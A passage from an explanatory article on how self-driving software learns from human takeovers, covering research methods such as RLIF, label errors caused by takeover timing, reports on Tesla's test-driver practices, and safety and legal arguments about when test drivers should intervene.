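The researchers also used the takeovers to estimate which situations the software could not handle. They trained several networks and measured how much the networks' outputs differed at each takeover. They then set a threshold at the average difference over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the software collided about 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it. However, if a driver waits until the car is in more danger before taking over, the outputs will probably differ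 more, which raises the threshold. Kelly and colleagues found that even a modest increase in the threshold caused dangerous positions to be classed as safe.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, identified another weakness. They showed mathematically that software can copy recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. Their own method also uses the driving before the takeover. It learns a cost for each action in each situation and sorts the data into three groups:

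- The software's driving without a takeover is good enough, so its cost should be below a threshold.
- The last stretch before a takeover is bad, so its cost should be above the threshold.
- The human's actions after the takeover should cost less than any alternative.

They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car turning a sharp corner, and marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 m of driving, as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions consistently after 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. Human-gated DAgger needed 223 human steps, but its steering was about 60% jerkier because its data consisted largely of abrupt corrections. With behavioural cloning, the car still collided after 1,680 human steps.

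Spencer and colleagues also varied the timing of takeovers. In simulation, they replaced the human with a program whose tolerance for poor driving they could adjust. The driving software learned fastest when this tolerance was somewhere in the middle. If the program stepped in at the slightest deviation, the software never reached the varied situations it could have learned from, and if the program almost never stepped in, the software got too little correction. Because simulated crashes harm no one, the experiment doesn't show how long a driver on a real road should wait.

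*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the moment of takeover as the main signal for *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher score. The step just before an intervention scores −1 and every other step scores 0, so the software learns to avoid situations in which people intervene. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the software to make emergency stops, but it should learn to avoid the situations that require them.

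The penalty falls on a single step but also affects earlier ones. The software estimates the future penalties each situation leads to, counting distant ones slightly less. If each step of delay reduces a penalty by 1%, a situation 40 steps before a takeover that is certain to happen has an expected penalty of about 67% of the full amount. If the software usually gets out of that situation without a takeover, the estimate is smaller. With enough data, the method can therefore partly correct for a single nervous driver.

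Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots and a real robot arm, but not on driving. In one simulation, the expert making the corrections could reach only about 15% of the reference score. On a scale where the reference is 100, software trained with human-gated DAgger scored 25 and software trained with RLIF scored 108. In a simulated task of turning a pen in a robotic hand, RLIF's average score fell from 78 to 35 when the expert intervened at random moments. With a person supervising, the real robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. RLIF can therefore learn from an unskilled expert, but its performance depends heavily on when the expert intervenes.

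### Label errors in a ten-second clip

Suppose a ten-second clip shows a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, which it would hit at the end of the clip if nobody acted. At second 4, the car is 120 m away and should start slowing down, but it doesn't because the software has not detected the vehicle. One driver takes over at second 5, with 100 m left, and brakes at 2 m/s². Another takes over at second 8, with 40 m left, and has to brake at 5 m/s².

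If engineers treat everything before the takeover as acceptable, they mislabel one second of bad driving in the early driver's clip and four seconds in the late driver's. They can instead mark a fixed stretch before each takeover as bad, as Spencer and colleagues did, but the labels will be wrong for however many seconds that stretch differs from the driver's delay.

| Stretch marked as bad | Takeover at second 5 | Takeover at second 8 |
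|---|---|---|
| None | 1 s of bad driving marked acceptable | 4 s of bad driving marked acceptable |
| 1 s | No error | 3 s of bad driving marked acceptable |
| 4 s | 3 s of good driving marked bad | No error |

No fixed length is right for both drivers. In a real clip, engineers would also have to work out when the mistake began, which the pedal and steering signals don't show.

The two clips can also contradict each other. If engineers mark the second before each takeover as bad, they label holding speed between 120 m and 100 m from the vehicle as wrong in the early driver's clip and fine in the late driver's. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of inconsistent labels in a racing game where the simulated expert often judged similar-looking situations differently. The software improved quickly at first but then stopped improving. Owners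 of supervised cars are probably less consistent than that expert, since each has a different idea of when to step in.

RLIF avoids choosing a length, but its penalty can land on the wrong action. Suppose the late driver decides to brake at second 7.5 and needs half a second to press the pedal. If the software detects the vehicle and starts braking at second 7.8, it is already braking in the step just before the takeover, so it is penalised for braking, which was the right action, though late.

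The timing also affects the demonstration. The late driver shows how to stop hard from 40 m but not what to do at 100 m. The early driver shows the gentle stop that engineers would want the software to learn.

But the early driver's takeover may have been precautionary, so the clip does not show that the software failed. If the software was about to brake at second 8, engineers would have marked a second of harmless driving as bad. Training on that label would probably make the software slow down earlier, which few passengers would mind. A bigger problem is that the clip is a poor test for the next version, because a version still holding its speed at second 5 may or may not be faulty. Some testers therefore conclude that early takeovers destroy useful data. Takeovers from personal preference, like many in the Porsche study, also add labels where the software made no mistake.

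### Recent methods that allow for timing

*Q-OIL* (2026) offers evidence that people take over in response to a run of poor behaviour. It analyses real human interventions and compares the software's action with the best available one at each step. The software's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. The difference was that progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. Blaming only the last step before a takeover would therefore often miss the cause.

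*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tested delay by making every simulated expert intervene a fixed number of steps late. RLIF performed worse with the delay, while the paper's own method, RIFT, held up. RIFT also did better than RLIF when the researchers added unneeded interventions and left out needed ones. The experiments used simulated control tasks, and a fixed delay is probably easier to learn from than the varying delays of real drivers.

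*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) uses a more realistic model of delay. Its simulated expert intervenes once the software's total error over a recent period exceeds a threshold, so a higher threshold means a later takeover. A high threshold could represent a driver who trusts the car, although the drivers on Volvo's track may have delayed for other reasons.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes another approach, which predicts where the software is heading. Once a second, the system forecasts the car's movement over the next second, assuming that the software repeats its current action, and shows the forecast to the human. If the human takes over, the system records the human's action as better than the software's, and records the same preference for the first few positions in the forecast, which the car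 never reached. The software then learns from both the human's driving and these preferences.

In the ten-second clip, the early driver brakes at 2 m/s² from 100 m. At ten steps a second, the next four forecast positions are 98, 96, 94 and 92 m away, and braking at 2 m/s² is about right at each. Thirty steps ahead, the car would be 40 m away and would need to brake at 5 m/s², so using 2 m/s² as the label there would teach the software to brake far too gently.

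Cai and colleagues describe this trade-off mathematically. They show that the gap between the human's performance and the software's is at most of the order of

√(*ε* + *δ*ₚ) + *δ*ₛ

where *ε* is the error left after training, *δ*ₚ measures how wrong the borrowed labels are, and *δ*ₛ measures how far the situations in the training data differ from those the software gets into. Extending the labels further ahead reduces *δ*ₛ but increases *δ*ₚ. In their driving simulator, the best choice was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

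After 10,000 training steps supervised by a real person, who drove for 2,900 of them, the software completed 76% of its test routes. The whole experiment took 12 minutes. The best rival method completed 46% with 4,900 human steps, and the human driver completed 95%. Spencer and colleagues' method, which had succeeded on the model car, completed 1% with 6,900 human steps, so these results depend heavily on the task. Behavioural cloning completed no routes, even with 20,000 human steps.

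A one-second forecast is too short for ordinary roads. At 20 m/s it covers only 20 m, less than the car's shortest stopping distance, so braking can't prevent a collision by the time the forecast shows it. A longer forecast would be less accurate, for the same reasons that replays of early takeovers are. Because the forecast assumes that the software never changes its action, it would show a crash even if the software was about to brake. The method applies the human's judgement to more situations without checking whether it was right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the human always knows the best action, and that they tested only in simulation.

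Researchers training robots have a similar problem when a human helps partway through a task. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) points out that if the robot then succeeds, crediting the whole attempt rewards the mistake that made help necessary. The paper instead gives credit or blame only for what the robot does after the human hands back control. Engineers could do the same for driving without knowing when the mistake began, but they would learn nothing from the outcome about the seconds before the takeover, including the four seconds of good driving in the example.

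All these methods require a record of who was in control at each moment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording both what the software proposed and what the machine did during a takeover. For a car, this would show whether the software was about to brake when the driver did, provided the software kept running in the background. Its later proposals would be harder to interpret, because they would respond to a situation the driver had already changed.

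Researchers now use takeovers as training data for driving software. *TakeAD* (2025) starts with software already trained by imitation, trains it to copy what an expert did after taking over, then trains it to prefer the expert's behaviour to its own. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) aims to teach software to act proactively, using human takeovers that it describes as imperfect. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) avoids learning from interventions in this way, partly because ordinary drivers can't be expected to intervene as consistently as experts.

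### What companies do with takeovers

Published experiments show what training on takeovers can do, but not how carmakers use it. A subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker SAIC helped fund Kelly and colleagues' study, and SAIC supplied the car, but this does not show that SAIC trains its commercial systems this way. Waymo replays takeovers to develop fixes, so they serve as test cases, but this does not establish whether its software also learns by copying the driver.

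In May 2026, Reuters described Tesla's training work based on interviews with nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Labellers watch video from customers' cars, annotate good and bad driving, and pass problems to engineers. Three former employees said that one team focused on near misses with pedestrians. Two said they had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second after Full Self-Driving failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Two others recalled clips from 2025 in which cars using the system nearly hit children.

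Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Several former employees described similar failures, which makes the account more credible, but they can't say how common such takeovers are. Labellers saw only the clips assigned to them, and managers tightly controlled access to the near misses. It is unclear how the labellers knew that the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian and was not just about to brake late.

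Human labellers could solve the problem in the ten-second clip by watching it and marking second 4 as the start of the mistake. Reuters does not report whether Tesla's labellers mark clips this way, or whether Tesla trains its software to copy what drivers do after taking over. Readers therefore cannot tell from its account how many seconds of bad driving before a late takeover might be labelled as acceptable.

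The choice of clips also matters. Four former employees said managers often started new projects, including one on railway crossings, after news reports or social media posts showed the software making mistakes. This directs effort to errors people have noticed, and an error hidden by an early takeover is unlikely to be noticed. Two screens in the Utah office displayed miles between interventions, which one former employee said went "up and down like the stock market".

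Spencer and colleagues told the human expert in their model-car experiment to intervene as consistently as possible. Tesla can't expect that of its customers. A company that employs test drivers can give them a common rule for when to take over, but it must then decide how long they should wait before intervening.

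## Should test drivers let a manoeuvre play out?

In 2024, current and former Tesla employees told Business Insider about a test team whose members took over only to prevent a collision. Business Insider interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three Autopilot engineers, most of whom asked to remain anonymous. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) retells their accounts for The Drive.

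The programme, Project Rodeo, had several teams. The "golden manual" team followed the traffic rules and used no driver assistance. The "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive. According to the interviews, cars ran red lights and stop signs, crossed double yellow lines and broke speed limits on public roads. When drivers took over because a situation felt uncomfortable, supervisors told them they had acted too soon. Drivers on other teams also felt they had to let risky situations continue, or even create them, to keep their jobs.

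John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said on the record that he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. If he meant the stop line at a junction, a car arriving at 10 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² would travel about another 7 m, enough to carry it over a pedestrian crossing. Another former tester said his car came within three feet of a cyclist before he braked. The cyclist jumped off his bike in terror, and the trainer in the car called the late reaction "perfect".

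These accounts deserve some weight because drivers and engineers independently gave the same reason for waiting. But people who agree to talk to a reporter may be the unhappiest, and Braga cites no written instructions and no reply from Tesla. None of the people interviewed had been in a crash involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), but this is only mildly reassuring. If the nine drivers had each covered 30,000 miles, their 270,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above one crash per 90,000 miles, with 95% confidence. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

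### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Teslarati's *Tesla robotaxi test details shared in recent report* relays a 2025 account of about 300 operators driving through Austin, reportedly as part of Project Rodeo. Tesla assigned them to routes, including "critical" ones, where it encouraged drivers to avoid manual interventions, and "adversarial" ones, which simulated tricky situations. Encouraging drivers to avoid interventions is a looser instruction than telling them to wait for an imminent collision. The account again comes from unnamed people talking to the same outlet.

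On July 27, 2026, former manager Javier Medrano sued Tesla in federal court in Houston. Independent en Español's *Probadores de autos autónomos de Tesla habrían estado tan saturados* identifies the test drivers he managed as the Rodeo team's critical intervention operators. According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, they deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and intervened at the last possible moment.

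The lawsuit is mainly about staffing. Medrano alleges that Tesla increased his fleet from 15 operators to 38, although its own safety baseline was 15 per manager, and that it fired him after he complained. *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* (Richman, 2026) reports that Medrano worked up to 80 hours a week and that Tesla refused his requests for time off and more staff. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, his duties included auditing camera footage, riding along with drivers and investigating incidents. If each operator drove one eight-hour shift a day, 38 operators would have produced about 300 hours of footage daily for one person to audit.

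That matters for takeover timing, because a company that asks drivers to wait needs someone to check how well they judge the remaining margin. Medrano's claims are unproven. He is representing himself and now works for a rival carmaker, and Tesla did not respond to Electrek or The Independent.

### What engineers gain from waiting

Braga quotes a former Autopilot engineer who wanted to know what led the car to its decision and complained that drivers who step in too early cut the record short. Another former engineer compared the driver to a parent who never lets go of a child's bicycle. The engineers are right that an early takeover prevents anyone from seeing how the manoeuvre would have ended, and later analysis cannot fully recover that outcome.

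The value of the seconds lost to a takeover depends on what engineers want to learn. When a car approaches a red light without slowing, they need to know whether the software missed the light, assigned it to the wrong lane or planned to brake late. The software's detections and planned path may show which of these happened well before the car reaches the junction. Letting the car cross the line adds little to the diagnosis. This argument is weaker for software in which a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because there may be few intermediate decisions to inspect.

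Developers also learn less from each repeat of a failure. The first time a software version runs a red light, its developers learn of the fault, but the twentieth time mainly helps them estimate how often it happens. If a driver let 100 doubtful approaches to red lights play out and the software failed in 5, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 2% to 11%. Narrowing that range much would require hundreds more approaches, each with other people on the road.

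Supporters of waiting can also argue that simulation is limited, especially after an early takeover. But collecting better data from a real interaction means exposing a real cyclist to the car. Even then, once the tester brakes, the cyclist is reacting to the tester, so the record doesn't show how the cyclist and the software would have resolved the conflict.

Tesla also gets examples of late takeovers without asking anyone to wait, including the last-second ones in the customer clips described earlier. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* reports that other clips show crashes and collisions with animals in which the car sometimes did not brake. These clips are a biased sample of FSD's errors, but they weaken the claim that engineers would never see the software's worst decisions if test drivers took over early.

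### Judging the last safe moment

A policy of waiting relies on drivers knowing when to take over. Training should help, because a tester who expects errors is less likely to assume the car will brake. On Volvo's test track, drivers with low trust in the car started steering 0.8 seconds earlier than those with high trust.

Waymo (2022) describes a model of human response timing based on recordings of everyday driving. In the model, response time starts when events violate the driver's expectations. Drivers respond quickly if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes hard, and more slowly if a conflict builds up gradually. A car failing to slow for a red light is a gradual conflict, since nothing changes at the moment of the error. Test drivers may therefore respond most slowly in the situations where waiting seems easiest.

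Experience with the software can also mislead test drivers. In AMCI's 2024 test, FSD could handle the same scenario flawlessly dozens of times and then fail unexpectedly, according to Dnistran (2024), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test*. A tester who has watched the software handle a junction 36 times in a row can be 95% confident only that its failure rate there is below about 8%.

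The last safe moment also depends on conditions the tester can't measure. A driver who has learned how late the car can brake on a dry road will brake too late on a wet one. Braking at the limit also gives the driver behind the least warning.

### When waiting is the safer choice

Acting early has a cost, because a driver who brakes for no good reason may cause a rear-end collision. Suppose that the software would fail in a share *p* of the situations that make a driver doubtful. An early takeover carries a crash risk *a*, and a late takeover, after the software has failed, carries a larger risk *b*. If the software's own late recoveries never cause a crash, a driver who always acts early has a risk of *a* per situation, and one who waits has a risk of *p* × *b*. Waiting is safer only if

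*p* < *a*/*b*

With the invented risks used earlier, 0.1% for an early takeover and 2% for a late one, waiting is safer only if the software fails in fewer than 5% of doubtful situations. At a failure rate of 20%, waiting is four times as dangerous as taking over early, and at 1% it is one-fifth as dangerous.

This reason for waiting has nothing to do with data, and it seems to grow stronger as the software improves. But the result is very sensitive to *b*. In the Volvo experiment, 28% of drivers hit the obstacle when the car neither braked nor warned them. If *b* were 28%, waiting would be safer only if the software failed in fewer than 1 in 280 doubtful situations. Test drivers should do better than surprised volunteers, but a company would have to measure by how much before it could justify waiting on these grounds.

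### Koopman and Osyk's safety argument

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, give a reason to expect *b* to rise as *p* falls. As in the earlier calculation for supervised fleets, they multiply the software's failure rate by the share of failures the supervisor does not handle. They argue that a supervisor's ability to handle failures varies nonlinearly with how often the software fails, so more mature software can be harder to supervise safely.

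The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers.

| Miles between software failures | Share the supervisor fails to handle | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 5,000,000 |

Software that fails every 100 miles keeps the driver busy and alert. After a tenfold improvement, the car crashes twice as often, because the driver has begun to relax while failures are still common. The crash rate falls later, when failures become so rare that even a poor supervisor is enough. A company that gives its test drivers more freedom as the software improves could be loosening its rules when crashes are most likely.

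*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay on the rationale for test drivers, argues that drivers using ordinary cruise control stay alert because they adjust it every few miles, and that they rarely fail to brake when traffic slows ahead. If that is right, telling testers to avoid interventions both delays the takeover and removes the small corrections that keep them ready to make a large one.

Koopman and Osyk propose that a credible safety case for road testing, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, should include three conditions:

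1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor manages the failure adequately.
3. The software fails in ways that a human can effectively supervise.

Telling drivers to wait puts the first condition at risk because it uses up the time they have to respond. It also makes the second condition harder to meet, since a driver who acts at the last moment can only brake hard or swerve.

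The third condition rules out waiting when some errors occur, however good the driver is. If the software steers abruptly towards a barrier one metre away, the car will hit it before anyone can respond. A developer that expects such errors should keep the car away from barriers rather than count on a driver's reflexes.

Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe shows how late a software decision can come. According to BTW Media's account of the NTSB's findings, after the system detected the pedestrian, it kept changing its classification of her and discarding its record of her movement. It determined that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 20 m/s, an attentive operator who had waited for that decision would have had 24 m left, less than the car in the earlier example needs to stop at full braking. The NTSB also criticised Uber for ineffective oversight of operators and failure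 to manage complacency.

### Risks to people outside the car

A test driver is paid and knows about the test, but the cyclist in Braga's account had no say in it and got none of the information he needed to judge the risk.

Defenders of road testing can reply that nobody consents to sharing the road with learner drivers either. Society accepts learners because everyone has to start somewhere and because an instructor can step in. That comparison supports testing on public roads but not waiting to intervene, since an instructor who let a learner run a red light to see what would happen would lose the public's trust and probably be fired. The engineer's bicycle analogy doesn't justify waiting either, because the child who falls off is the one learning to ride.

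The usual justification for letting a manoeuvre play out is that better software will save lives later. In slides for a presentation to San Francisco's transportation authority, Koopman (2023), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the claim that future improvements justify taking chances now among the industry's overstated claims, and he recommends a policy of "do no harm". In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he describes advocates who see a moral imperative to deploy the technology, and he argues that a net reduction in harm is only the starting point for deciding what is safe enough.

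If software is 20% safer than human drivers, it prevents about 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, at the death rate Kalra and Paddock used. If a fleet running it drives a billion miles a month, launching one month sooner would save about two lives. A larger fleet would save more, so the lives saved could justify some risk in testing.

The case for waiting depends on whether it brings the launch forward at all. The best evidence that it does is a simulation by Spencer and colleagues, in which the software learned fastest when the supervisor was moderately tolerant of its mistakes, but crashes in that experiment had no consequences. On a real road, a serious crash can delay a programme by far more than a month. Koopman makes this point in his slides: "One bad day cancels a lot of good days." Even if waiting did more good than harm overall, the people put at risk during testing would not necessarily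 be the people saved later.

### What developers tell their drivers

*Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?*, an essay on how companies validate self-driving cars, reports that Google told its safety drivers to take control at any sign of doubt. Google did not want them to wait and see whether the car would brake for children crossing the road. According to the essay, many companies also put a second person in the car to monitor the software and tell the driver when to take over.

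This is a second-hand description of an older policy, but Waymo's published results fit it. More than 99.9% of the disengagements in its 2019 data led to no contact in simulation, as one would expect if drivers took over early. A company that chooses early takeovers needs a good simulator to estimate what would have happened without them, so a company with a poor simulator is more tempted to have its drivers wait.

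Other developers have said less about timing. Braga reports that Cruise and Waymo said they test software rigorously in controlled environments or consider their systems "fundamentally different" from Tesla's. Companies interviewed by Consumer Reports said they limited software tests to private tracks, used trained safety drivers, or did both. Their representatives declined to address questions about Tesla directly. These statements describe who supervises the car, but not when that person is supposed to act, and even a trained driver can follow a bad instruction.

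### What the law requires

Under the definition in California's 2026 regulations, a test driver must monitor the road and the system and be able to take over immediately "whenever necessary to ensure traffic safety", according to the California DMV's explanation.

The definition doesn't say when the driver must take over. A driver with a foot over the brake who lets the car roll towards a red light for another second can still take over immediately. But that ability has to be enough to ensure safety, and it no longer is once the car is too close to stop in the time the driver needs to react and brake. Training a driver to brake only after the wheels touch a stop line would be hard to reconcile with the definition, because by then the car can't stop before the crossing.

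California's rules do not cover supervised systems, so a Tesla employee testing FSD as a Level 2 system would not legally count as a test driver. Ordinary traffic law still applies, and a tester who lets the car run a red light is breaking it. Bernal said that nobody told him to break the law deliberately but that it was strongly implied. An employee in that position bears the legal risk of collecting data for the company.

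### Setting the boundary in advance

A company could set a *takeover boundary* before the drive instead of letting the driver decide when to intervene. The driver leaves the software alone until the car crosses the boundary and then always takes over. For a stationary obstacle, the boundary could be the last point at which a driver who needs one second to respond could still stop by braking at 5 m/s². At a speed of *v* m/s, that point is 1 + *v*/10 seconds from impact.

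The next table compares this boundary with the moment at which smoothly driving software would begin to brake at 3 m/s².

| Speed | Software starts to brake | Driver must decide | Time to see the software brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.7 s before impact | 2.0 s before impact | None |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 3.3 s before impact | 3.0 s before impact | 0.3 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 5.0 s before impact | 4.0 s before impact | 1.0 s |

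At low speed, the driver has no chance to see whether the software will brake, because the one-second response takes up a larger part of a shorter approach. Waiting is more acceptable at low speed only because a mistake does less damage, and this applies much more to hitting a parked van than to hitting a child.

The main advantage of a boundary is that people can observe whether the software had begun to brake by that point, whereas they cannot observe whether it would have crashed. If it had not begun to brake, the company can count that as a defect, even if the software would have stopped the car a moment later. A boundary also makes takeovers by different drivers comparable, which would make them more useful as training labels.

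This rule is hard to apply. Drivers can't calculate 1 + *v*/10 while watching traffic, so the car would have to sound a tone. The tone would need a separate sensor, because one that relied on the sensors and software under test would not sound for any obstacle the software had missed, which is the case that matters most. Waymo found that no fixed response time suits every scenario, so one second will also be too short for some drivers in some situations. Allowing 1.5 seconds would move the boundary half a second earlier and leave a driver at 20 m/s no time to see the software brake.

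### Waiting where little can go wrong

Many doubts that prompt a takeover do not involve danger. A car may hesitate behind a parked van, choose the wrong lane or miss a turning. If the road is clear and the worst outcome is a detour, a tester can let the manoeuvre finish so that engineers get a complete record. In these cases the engineers' complaint about early takeovers is fair, and waiting does not harm anyone outside the car.

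A workable rule would tell the driver to wait only if no pedestrian or cyclist is nearby, an error could at worst cause inconvenience, and the car is either moving slowly or has plenty of empty space around it. This rule would not allow waiting in the red-light and cyclist cases in the Project Rodeo accounts. It would also exclude much of what engineers most want to see.

Test tracks can show some of what would have happened without a takeover. If a driver takes over early as the car approaches a cyclist, engineers can rebuild the scene with a soft dummy and let the same software version complete the manoeuvre. Tesla has access to a suitable track, since Teslarati describes about six hours of closed-track testing with Austin's emergency services, using around 60 drivers and vehicles to imitate traffic.

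Supporters of waiting can point out that engineers can stage only the situations they already know about, which is a good reason to test on roads. But the car can record an unexpected situation even if the driver takes over early, and engineers can then re-create the dangerous seconds on a track.

The number of track tests needed is a more serious limit. If a fleet records 10,000 takeovers a month and engineers restage a random 60 of them on a track with no collisions, as many as 5% of the takeovers could still have prevented one. Finding rare failures this way would take far more tests, so engineers would have to use replay to choose suspicious cases for the track. Random tests would still be useful for catching errors in the replay.

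### Owners who prefer not to intervene

Owners of supervised self-driving cars have no manager to tell them they took over too soon, but they have other reasons to wait, such as Tesla's counter of miles since the last intervention. Those who film themselves trying to complete a trip without touching the controls also risk disappointing their viewers if they take over. A video of a successful trip doesn't show how many times the driver nearly took over, and failed attempts may never appear online.

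Owners are also in a worse position than employees to wait before taking over. They have no training in recovering from errors, no colleague watching the software and no engineer who will study the result in detail. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that the safety of supervised cars depends on the driver's ability to intervene effectively, and that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between a supervised system and a driverless one. An owner who believes the car is nearly driverless will see less reason to step in.

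When a late takeover goes wrong, the manufacturer may blame the owner. In the Houston Cybertruck case described earlier, Tesla has responded that Justine Saint Amour did not use the care of a reasonably prudent person, according to *Justine Saint Amour v. Tesla*. She argues that forcing a driver to go from not driving to driving is a defect. There is no evidence that she waited on purpose, and the court has not decided who is right. But an owner who did wait to see what the car would do would have a weaker answer to the same defence.

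Clearer signals from the car could reduce the temptation to wait. In its inquiry into FSD and traffic violations, NHTSA is assessing whether the car shows its planned actions accurately, conspicuously and early enough for a driver to supervise and intervene. If drivers could see at 5 seconds that the car planned to stop, they would learn less by waiting until 2 seconds. The display would have to show the planned braking as well as the detected obstacle.

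Tesla also asks owners why they took over, which recovers some of the information lost when they take over early. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* describes a menu introduced in spring 2026 with the options "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other". Tesla soon changed "Other" to "Navigation". The menu did not let drivers decline to answer. Teslarati's writer, who sometimes takes over to back into a parking space for charging, usually chose "Preference", though he thinks this falsely suggests he was unhappy with the car. Still, an answer given seconds after a takeover is better evidence than a record of the disengagement alone, and drivers can give one without letting the manoeuvre play out.
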